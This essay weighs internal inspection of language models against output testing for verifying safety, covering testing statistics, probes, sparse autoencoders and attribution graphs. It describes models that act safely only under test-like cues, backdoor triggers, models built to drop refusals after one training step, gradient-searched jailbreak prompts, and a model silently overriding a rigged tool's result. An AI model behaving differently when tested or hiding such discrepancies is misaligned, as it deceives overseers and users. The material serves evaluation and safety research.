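# Can looking inside an AI model verify that it will avoid harmful, biased or false outputs, or must it be judged by what it does?

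## What is to be verified, and the two ways of looking

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and so do agents that write software or operate a computer for their users. Nobody programs a model's answers, which come from billions of numerical parameters set by training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Developers therefore still have to find out what a trained model will do.

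The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a review of research priorities from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, describes verification as assessing whether a system meets its specification. Here, the specification is that the model avoids harmful, biased or false outputs. Black-box evaluation judges the model only by the outputs it gives to chosen inputs. Internal inspection draws conclusions from the numbers inside the model that produce those outputs.

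### From text to numbers and back

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often thousands of them. The lists then go through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, so that the list for "bank" can come to reflect a "river" mentioned before it. A step called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position's list on its own, and often supplies stored facts. Neither step overwrites the list. Both add to it. With *h* for the list and ℓ for the layer, and leaving out a rescaling step, the rule is

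h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the list after the attention step. What leaves the last layer is thus the original token's numbers plus everything the layers have added. From the list at the final position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again, several hundred times for a 500-word answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought comes about token by token in the same way, so it counts as output.

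An activation is the list of numbers at a given layer and position. The model computes new activations for each text, but its weights, the parameters fixed by training, are the same for every input.

A person can learn nothing from looking at a raw activation. Single neurons are not much more informative, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept. If φ is such a direction and h is the activation, the product φ·h (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up the results) approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if it correlates with a concept and changing it also changes what the model does. Researchers test the second condition by steering, which means adding the direction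 to the activations and observing the model's behaviour. For example, they have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, though this does not show that refusal is encoded in that direction alone.

Networks also seem to store more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. For example, an activation of only two numbers is a point on a plane, which has room for two perpendicular directions. A network could instead put three features on the plane, at 120 degrees to each other. When one feature is active at strength 1, measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, so it is clear which feature is active. When two are active together, each measures only 0.5. Overlap causes little error as long as few features are active at once, and a space of thousands of dimensions has room for many directions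 that are almost perpendicular. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several concepts even in a network with enough neurons to give each concept its own, and that some concepts do not lie along straight directions.

### Levels of access, and what auditors do with them

The developer decides how much of this an outside evaluator can see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four levels of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of candidate tokens or a selection of activations. White-box access opens everything, including weights, activations and gradients (how much a small change in each number would change the output). It also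 allows fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Outside-the-box access covers documents and other material about how the developer made the model, including training data, code, methods and internal test results. An auditor can also get "de facto" white-box access through an interface that runs any analysis on the developer's machines without letting the weights leave.

Some sources use these terms differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that black-box access sometimes includes the chain of thought. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, and uses "grey-box" only when an investigator has a deployed system's logs but nothing from inside the model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal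 for independent audits of AI companies, most third-party evaluators had only black-box access as of December 2025.

Auditors with white-box access to a model often still judge it by its outputs. In a gradient-based attack, the auditor picks an output that the model should never give and uses gradients to estimate which changes to the prompt would make it more likely. Text comes in whole tokens and can't be adjusted by small amounts, so the search uses the gradients to choose promising swaps, tries them and repeats. The resulting prompt often looks like gibberish, which is why people guessing by hand would hardly ever find it. The auditor then runs the prompt and uses the model's answer as the evidence. Auditors also rely on outputs when they fine-tune a model to test it. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training and bring out abilities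 that had seemed absent.

| Technique | Access it needs | What the conclusion rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions, hand-written attacks | Black-box | Outputs |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | Grey-box | Outputs |
| Gradient-based attacks on the prompt | White-box | Outputs |
| Attacks that alter the activations directly | White-box | Outputs |
| Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities | White-box | Outputs of the altered model |
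| Reading concepts from activations | White-box, sometimes grey-box | Activations |
| Study of training data and methods | Outside-the-box | Documents and data |

Casper and colleagues also give an example of inspecting a model's internals directly. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With output tests, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a classifier on them to tell whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model lacks the information it would need to pander, which is stronger evidence than any number of transcripts. The reasoning is sound, but it seems unlikely that every classifier would fail when a user has just written "as a conservative". If a classifier succeeds, the auditor learns only that the activations contain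 the information, not that the model uses it to pander.

So the considerable evidence that white-box access uncovers more flaws does not by itself favour internal inspection, because such access can also improve output tests. Charnock and colleagues, for instance, recommend access to activations partly because it makes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) more effective.

### Harmful, biased and false outputs

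A harmful output is one that injures or endangers people, or helps someone do so. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an early version of a leading chatbot that occasionally produced threats; one user reported a message about blackmailing, hacking and exposing them. Such a message is a failure even if every other conversation goes well. A single failure by an agent can do even more harm, since one wrong action can permanently delete critical files. An evaluator who wants to rule out harm is therefore looking for a failure that may happen only once in a very large number of uses.

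An output is biased when it is part of a pattern in which the model treats people differently by group when group should make no difference. If a model that screens job applications rejects one woman, that alone doesn't show bias, because she may have lacked the qualifications. Bias shows up when, across hundreds of pairs of otherwise identical applications, the ones with men's names do better. Because this difference is an average, a moderate sample can give a useful estimate of it. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Casper and colleagues caution that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning.

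Whether an output is false depends on the world. One entry in the AI Incident Database, a public log of things that have gone wrong with AI, concerns made-up citations in a book on machine learning. Such a citation is false because the work it cites doesn't exist, and checking that requires more than the sentence and the activations behind it. A correct statement about who holds an office can become false after an election, with no change in the model. Singapore AISI distinguishes dishonesty, in which the model asserts something contrary to what it internally "believes", from plain error, in which it never formed an accurate assessment. Activations might reveal dishonesty, but they are less promising for detecting error, because the internal assessment is wrong too.

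### What "verify" can mean

In the strictest sense, to verify is to prove that something never happens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) defines the task as showing, for a model M, a requirement R and a set of inputs D, that R(M(w)) = 1 for every input w in D. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts, and a verifier that sees only outputs must in the worst case try them all. A proof that uses the weights can cover many inputs at once. This has worked for small networks. For example, researchers proved exact safety properties of a neural network for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the practical limit of such methods at a few thousand neurons.

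Understanding a network's insides can make proofs about it shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) showed this for one-layer transformers whose only task was to pick the largest of several numbers. The more the researchers understood of the mechanism, the more efficiently they could prove a minimum accuracy. Nobody can yet do this for the models that companies release. Even where it works, formal verification gives its 100% guarantee only under specified assumptions, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes. R must also be stated mathematically, which is possible for "the aircraft turns away" but so far not for "the answer is harmless".

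A more modest aim is to bound the rate of failure. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. Levy and Perl propose a similar standard for AI, in which a public authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs. Testers would then sample inputs and calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate, without access to the internals. On the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks, which are small enough for an exact count, the statistical estimate came within 1% of the right answer and took under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. But such a bound covers only the kind of input that the testers sampled, and Levy and Perl's method leaves out deliberate attacks, which are a large part of the problem for a public chatbot. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns that statistical guarantees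 may also miss rare events. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) considers the case of a model that gives only safe answers in a small trial but then reveals dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests.

Most evaluation of large models only raises confidence in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors with a few weeks of black-box access might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The third level calls for white-box access and extensive interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside models) over several years. The fourth adds tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections, but still offers no absolute guarantee. For the models now on the market, the case for looking inside depends on whether internal findings would change how confident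 a careful evaluator already is from output tests.

### Scoring a detector

Many of the relevant experiments test a detector, which scores each answer by how suspicious it is. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random bad answer scores higher than a random good one. Suppose a detector gives three deceptive answers the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four honest answers 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer, the deceptive answer scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

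Whoever uses the detector has to choose a threshold, the score above which it flags an answer. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three deceptive answers and wrongly flags one of the four honest ones. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, is 25%. At 0.7, it still catches two deceptive answers and wrongly flags none of the honest ones.

When bad cases are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its AUROC is high. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property from a model's activations, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on tests of concealment. These probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. If 100 of a model's million answers were deceptive, a probe with those rates would catch nearly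 all of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless answers, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust either kind of evidence. Critics of output tests, including Seth and Sankarapu, argue that a model that hides a flaw during testing produces the same results as a model without the flaw. Those who favour looking inside, including Casper and colleagues, hold that understanding a model's computations can provide evidence against failures that no tester has managed to provoke. Defenders of behavioural testing reply that outputs are what reach the user, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum an audit needs because its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Sceptics of internal inspection point out that a correct account of one mechanism can still miss others that produce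 the same behaviour, a limit that Barez and colleagues also accept.

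## The case against relying on output tests

Before release, a developer can test a model on thousands or even millions of questions, but users will ask it billions, including kinds that nobody thought to test. Output tests are therefore a sample, and how well a sample without failures predicts the model's later behavior depends on how rare failures are and how closely the tests resemble real use.

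### Rare failures

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction ε of queries. Suppose also that the tests are independent random draws from the queries that users will send, and that the testers recognise a failure when they see one. A single test misses the failure with probability 1 − ε, so m tests all miss it with probability

(1 − ε)^m,

which for small ε is very close to e^(−εm). Testers who want a probability of 1 − η of seeing at least one failure need this number to be no larger than η, which takes about

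m = ln(1/η)/ε

tests. For a 95% chance, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is almost exactly 3. A failure that happens once in 100,000 queries therefore takes about 300,000 tests, and one that happens once in a billion takes about three billion.

If a tester runs 10,000 tests without a failure, they can rule out only failure rates above 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would still pass every test 5% of the time. Over a billion queries, that rate would produce 300,000 failures. The true rate might also be zero, and the test results would look the same. This uncertainty matters much more for harmful outputs than for bias, which is an average over many decisions.

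Real models do have rare failures. A chatbot usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can refuse the same question thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models with safety training, such as a request for help with an email that would trick people into revealing their banking details. None of the requests used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always taking the most probable token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, so a test with one answer per request would have rated the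 two models equally safe.

Some of that jump could come from errors by the model that graded the answers. Each request got 10,000 answers, so if the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would look unsafe for a model that never failed. But only 17.9% of the requests got a flagged answer from Olmo-3-7B. If the grader errs equally often on every model's answers, its errors can explain at most 17.9 percentage points of Llama's 74%. Angell and colleagues also show how to estimate such rates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

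### What engineers concluded about critical software

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with software that flies aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. At that rate, the system would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

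How much should a clean run reassure anyone? Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for an observer who has no information beforehand and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the plausibility of a rate λ is proportional to e^(−λt₀). A system with that rate survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over all the rates gives

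P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a given time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without a failure. After 1,000 hours, for example, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. If we count queries instead of hours, a model that has passed all 10,000 of its tests has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through a billion queries without a failure.

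An observer can be more confident than this only if they had good reasons for confidence before the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who can test for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start. A developer's track record provides only limited reassurance. If its last n products all met the requirement, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or six in seven after five successes. Even this assumes that the new product is like the old ones, which seems risky for a language model with new abilities.

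Evidence from inside a model might justify confidence that a clean run of tests can't, but Butler and Finelli concluded that knowing a system's internal structure would not solve the problem. They considered a system in which three separately written programs vote on each output. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs. That independence has to be established, however. In an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, versions among 27 written for the same task failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Knowing the structure doesn't reduce the testing needed to rule out rare joint failures. Multiplying the miss rate of output tests by the miss rate of an internal detector requires the same evidence of independence, because a flaw that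 is hard to provoke may also be hard to read from the activations.

Developers fix the failures they find, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command-and-control system that its developers tested and repaired. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Frequent faults turn up early, and each later repair removes a rarer one. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so earlier test results no longer fully apply. This problem is probably worse for language models, because further training changes weights that many unrelated answers depend on.

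One part of the argument is out of date. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed out that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. They also objected to being credited with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They thought the doubt now lay in whether one can trust the test equipment and whatever decides if an output is right. For a language model, 300,000 tests are affordable, but the grader has to be excellent. A grader that overlooks half of all failures doubles the number of tests needed, and a grader of false outputs has to know the facts.

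Everything so far depends on the tests resembling real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

### When test inputs differ from real use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies a model with a hidden switch that certain inputs, called triggers, turn on. On every other input, the model's outputs are the same as a safe model's. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the test inputs but at least a share δ of the inputs in deployment. This can happen without deception. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose developers rarely tested it in snow, and whose owner lives where it snows all the time.

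Each output has a loss between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). L is the difference between the average loss on triggers and the average loss on other inputs. The tester wants to estimate the deployment risk, which is the average loss in real use, from m random test inputs. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

for either the safe model or the one with the switch. Suppose that triggers turn up in 1 of 100,000 test inputs but in 1 of 10 real ones, and that the model with the switch always fails on triggers and never otherwise. Its deployment risk is 10%, and the safe model's is zero. After 10,000 tests the bound is (0.1/4) × 0.905, or about 2.3 percentage points.

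The proof starts with the case where none of the 10,000 tests contains a trigger, which has a probability of about 90%. The results are then identical for both models, so the tester must give both the same estimate. An estimate of zero is right for the safe model and 10 points off for the other, while an estimate of 5% is 5 points off for each. For any estimate, the average of the two errors is at least δL/2. Multiplying this by the chance of seeing no trigger gives (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m, and the larger of the two errors is at least their average. This bound is twice Srivastava's, because the published proof uses a statistical test between the two models, which loses a factor of two.

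The bound shrinks as m grows. After 300,000 tests, the factor (1 − ε)^m is down to 5%, so a tester who ran that many would probably have found this trigger. But the tester doesn't know ε. If the trigger never occurs among the test inputs, ε is zero and more tests of the same kind don't help.

A skilled tester, however, chooses questions deliberately and follows up on suspicious answers. Srivastava proves a bound for this case too, using a trigger set scattered over all possible inputs so that every question hits it with probability ε, however cleverly the tester chooses. The expected error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). This bound contains ε where the other has δ, because scattered triggers are just as rare in deployment. With ε at 1 in 100,000, the bound is less than three millionths, which is no obstacle in practice. Real triggers also tend to follow a pattern, and a tester who thinks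 of snow can test in snow. Srivastava also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can contain a trigger that no tester with realistic computing power could find without a secret key. These are all worst-case results about models built to defeat the tester, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers.

### Identical test records

Some critics of output tests make the more general argument that a record of good behaviour cannot distinguish an aligned model, which acts as its developers intend everywhere, from a merely compliant one, which does so only when its input contains some cue typical of tests. The cue could be a tidy format, a made-up company name or an empty file system. The model need not represent the situation as a test; its behaviour only has to depend on something that is more common in tests than in use.

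A test record is a series of messages o₁, o₂, … from the tester and answers a₁, a₂, … from the model. The probability of a given record is the product, over all the steps i, of

P(oᵢ | everything before) × π(aᵢ | everything before, and oᵢ),

where P describes how the tester chooses messages and π how the model answers. P is the same for both models because the tester is the same. If the two models also answer alike in every situation that the tests can produce, then π is the same too, and so is the probability of every possible record. No statistical method can tell the models apart from such records. Ten times as many tests from the same source would not change this, which makes the problem different from that of rare failures.

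The logic is sound, but the argument assumes that a merely compliant model exists that matches the aligned one throughout the tests and differs from it elsewhere. A large neural network can certainly implement such behaviour, but only experiments can show whether ordinary training produces it, and how often. The argument also holds for only one set of tests at a time, and testers can add tests without the usual cues.

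The gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use is also limited, because a model can respond to a difference only if its inputs contain one. Suppose an input is equally likely to come from tests or from real use, and the best possible classifier identifies the source correctly only 55% of the time. Then the model's failure rate in use can exceed its failure rate in tests by at most 10 percentage points. If the gap were larger, one could build a better classifier by guessing "real use" whenever the model fails and "test" otherwise. But 10 percentage points is still a large gap. To guarantee a gap of at most 1 in 10,000, a developer would need tests so realistic that no classifier could be right more than 50.005% of the time, and it is hard to see how a developer could make such tests or prove that they were realistic enough.

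### After the next update

Models also change after testing, when developers update them or customers fine-tune them on their own data. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of black-box testing can certify how a model will behave after even one more training step. Two models with different weights can produce exactly the same outputs, and the same training step can then change them in very different ways.

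Two models can give the same output for every input and still respond differently to further training. A model with two weights, whose output is w₂ × w₁ × x, shows this. In one version both weights equal 1, and in another w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both return x for every x, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other, so suppose a small training step lowers each weight by 0.01 times the other. In the first version, both weights fall to 0.99 and the output becomes about 0.98x. In the second, w₁ falls to 9.999 and w₂ falls by 0.1 to zero, so the output becomes zero for every input.

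Bakman and colleagues use the same freedom on a larger scale. They trained language models to refuse harmful requests at first, but to comply after a single training step on harmless data. The models passed standard jailbreak-resistance tests before that step and failed them after it. The same method worked for privacy and honesty, and more bad behaviour could be hidden in larger models. Bakman and colleagues created this weakness deliberately, so their experiments show that it can exist, but not whether ordinary training ever creates it.

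A developer who controls every update can run the tests again after each one. That does not work for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can retrain it without having to test the result. Before release, an auditor with white-box access could run trial updates and test the outputs afterwards, but only for the updates the auditor thinks of. The difference between a robust model and a fragile one is in the weights, so inspection could in principle find it.

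### Does the mathematics favour looking inside?

Srivastava argues, with a theorem, that inspection overcomes the limits on black-box testing. In the theorem, the evaluator has a probe designed to detect whether the hidden switch is on. Let α₁ be the share of triggers that the probe flags and α₀ the share of other inputs that it does not flag. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. A probe that flags 95% of triggers with a false positive rate of 1% has a quality of 0.94.

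The evaluator runs this probe on a sample of real inputs. If triggers make up a share p of them, the probe flags a share γp + (1 − α₀) on average, and the evaluator can solve this for p. When the probe flags 10.4% of the inputs, for instance, p is (0.104 − 0.01)/0.94, or 10%. The evaluator also grades the model's answers, separately for flagged and unflagged inputs, and from these grades works out the average loss on triggers and on other inputs. Together with p, they give the deployment risk. According to the theorem, the estimate is within ε_R of the truth with probability at least 1 − η if the evaluator has

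(18/(γ²ε_R²)) × ln(12/η)

samples from deployment and as many from the test distribution. (The tolerance ε_R has nothing to do with the trigger rate ε.) For a probe of quality 0.94, a tolerance of 0.01 and η = 0.05, that is about 1.1 million of each.

The comparison with black-box testing is unequal, though, because Srivastava's definitions let only the white-box evaluator sample real deployment inputs. With the same access, the black-box evaluator could run the model on those inputs, grade the answers and average the grades. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound on sampling error that Srivastava also uses, puts the number of samples needed for the same tolerance and confidence at ln(2/η)/(2ε_R²), or about 18,400. That is roughly sixty times fewer than the theorem requires with a probe.

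The proof also contains a mistake. The formulas that correct the average losses for the probe's errors leave out how many inputs the probe flagged and how many it didn't. If a model fails on every trigger and on nothing else, and triggers appear in 10% of real inputs, the true risk is 10%. With the same probe, Srivastava's formulas settle at about 5.8%, however many samples the evaluator collects. When the missing numbers are put back in, the probe cancels out and the formulas give the plain average of the graded answers, which the black-box evaluator would have computed anyway.

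The obstacle in Srivastava's model is thus the lack of real inputs, and the theorem gives no reason to think a probe makes up for it. A probe might still help where evaluators can collect real inputs but can't grade the answers, or where the switch leaves a trace in the activations even when it is off, but the theorem covers neither case. It also assumes the evaluator knows how often the probe catches a trigger, which is hard to measure for a trigger nobody has found.

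## The case for looking inside

Suppose two chatbots both refuse to help a user forge a prescription. An aligned one refuses because forgery is harmful, and a merely compliant one refuses because the conversation looks like a safety test. People who favour internal inspection hope to tell the two apart before release by examining how each comes to refuse.

Supporters of looking inside also argue that a model's answers are easier to fake than the processing behind them. A model computes its answers from its activations, so if it behaves differently in tests than in real use, its activations must differ too. Training rewards answers, so it can teach a model to give misleading ones, but it doesn't normally reward activations that mislead an inspector. This advantage weakens if the developer uses an internal detector during training, because the model may then learn to produce activations that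 get past the detector.

The argument shows that a trace exists, but not that anyone can recognise it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, no inspector with realistic computing power could recognise the trace. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce such weights, so the argument is strongest for models not built to resist inspection.

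### What its supporters hope for

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that he wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI. This check-up would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He wrote that looking for deceit through a model's behaviour is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because you might learn something from the answer but can't rely on it. He also argued that testers can discover a jailbreak only by finding a prompt that works, whereas someone who could see inside the model might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

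Amodei strongly expected such a scan to exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He imagined developers using the scan as doctors use MRI, to diagnose a problem, treat it and scan again. But a developer who keeps trying treatments until the scan looks clean is selecting for clean scans, and some of the treatments may only have hidden the problem.

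In 2026 supporters still hope to verify models by looking inside them, but they are cautious about their current tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a way to turn activations into readable text, and recommends looking for recurring themes and confirming findings by other methods before fully trusting them. Barez and colleagues think it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the language model GPT-5.6 is for now "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". Anyone can measure how often it solves a certain kind of maths problem, he writes, but nobody can predict that rate from how the model works.

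### Linear probes

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects texts with and without some property, such as deceptive and honest answers, runs them through the model and saves the activations at one layer. The probe is a direction and a threshold. The simplest way to find the direction is to subtract the average activation of the honest answers from that of the deceptive ones.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for deceptive answers and (1, 1) for honest ones. The direction w is then (2, 0). The score of an activation h is w·h, which is 6 for the average deceptive answer and 2 for the average honest one, so the halfway threshold is 4. An answer with the activation (2.5, 7) scores 5, and the probe flags it. The 7 doesn't affect the score because both groups have the same average for the second number. Many researchers instead use logistic regression,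 which adjusts the direction step by step until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. They can then use harmless texts to set a threshold with a false positive rate they are willing to accept.

A probe can look more accurate than it is. If each activation has 4,000 numbers and there are only 2,000 examples, some direction will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels at random. The researcher has to test the probe on new examples to learn whether it has found anything. Even a probe that passes this test may detect something that merely accompanies deception, such as role-play if all the deceptive examples came from role-play. A working probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Probably the biggest limit for an auditor is that a probe needs labelled examples, which aren't available for a flaw nobody has thought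 of.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features from a long list, which it learns during its own training. An encoder turns the activation h into a strength for each feature, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the features at those strengths to get a reconstruction ĥ:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e),  ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

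ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the columns of W_d are the feature directions, and b_e and b_d are constant offsets. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The penalty on total strength matters because there are usually many ways to write the same activation. In the earlier example, three features point at 120 degrees to each other, and the first two are active at strength 1. Because the three directions add up to zero, the strengths (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (11, 11, 10) all give the same activation. Their totals are 2, 5 and 32, so the penalty is lowest for the first, which is the true one. The encoder has to estimate the strengths in a single step, so in practice it only gets close to the true values.

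The same penalty makes an SAE miss weak features. For a single feature of true strength s, the SAE assigns the strength a that minimises (s − a)² + λa, which is a = s − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 appears as 0.9, and one of strength 0.08 disappears. Newer versions limit the number of active features in other ways, but they also have to leave something out.

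The features come without names, so a researcher, or more often a language model, reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label. One of Amodei's examples is "genres of music that express discontent". The label is a guess based on the strongest cases and may not fit the weaker ones. The list of features is also incomplete. Anthropic found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the list covers at most about 3% of the model's concepts, and an auditor who finds no feature for deception has learned little about whether the model represents deception.

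### Steering and attribution graphs

Probes and SAEs find patterns that accompany a concept. To test whether a pattern affects behaviour, researchers use steering, which replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the feature's direction and α sets how much of it is added. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

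A good steering experiment also pushes the model's activations by the same amount in a random direction, since any large disturbance changes what a model writes. If only the chosen direction has the predicted effect, it has some causal influence. But a strong push can produce activations that no real text would, so the model may not rely on that direction in normal use. A push without the predicted effect is also hard to interpret, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, or the model may be able to reach the same answer another way.

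An attribution graph traces how features affect one another as a model produces a particular output. Researchers replace the model's MLP steps with a substitute built from features like those of an SAE, run one prompt through it and estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The contribution is the feature's strength multiplied by the effect of a small change in that strength. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2, and a small increase in it raises the score of "Austin" by 1.5 times that increase, the feature contributes 3 to the score. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers found that "Dallas" activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

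*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses such a graph to examine a puzzling answer from Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The transcript alone doesn't show where the 491 came from. The model had worked out an answer before it used the tool, and in the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" from that answer outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

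A graph can miss backup mechanisms because its contributions are based on small changes. Suppose either of two features is enough to produce an answer, and the answer's score is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the features' strengths. If both strengths are 1, a small change in either has no effect on the score, so the graph gives both features a contribution of zero, even though removing both would reduce the score to zero. A graph also explains only one prompt. The substitute never reproduces the model perfectly, and the missing computation appears in the graph as unexplained error.

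### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor estimates the original activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction.

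Researchers express the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average guess has a squared error of 1 and the NLA's is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7.

A fresh copy of the model has never received an activation as input and writes nonsense when it gets one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be tracking at the point where each snippet stopped. They first trained both copies on these summaries, which brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser according to how accurately the reconstructor recovered the activation. The reconstructor, meanwhile, learned from the verbaliser's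 latest descriptions. This stage raised the FVE to 0.6–0.8.

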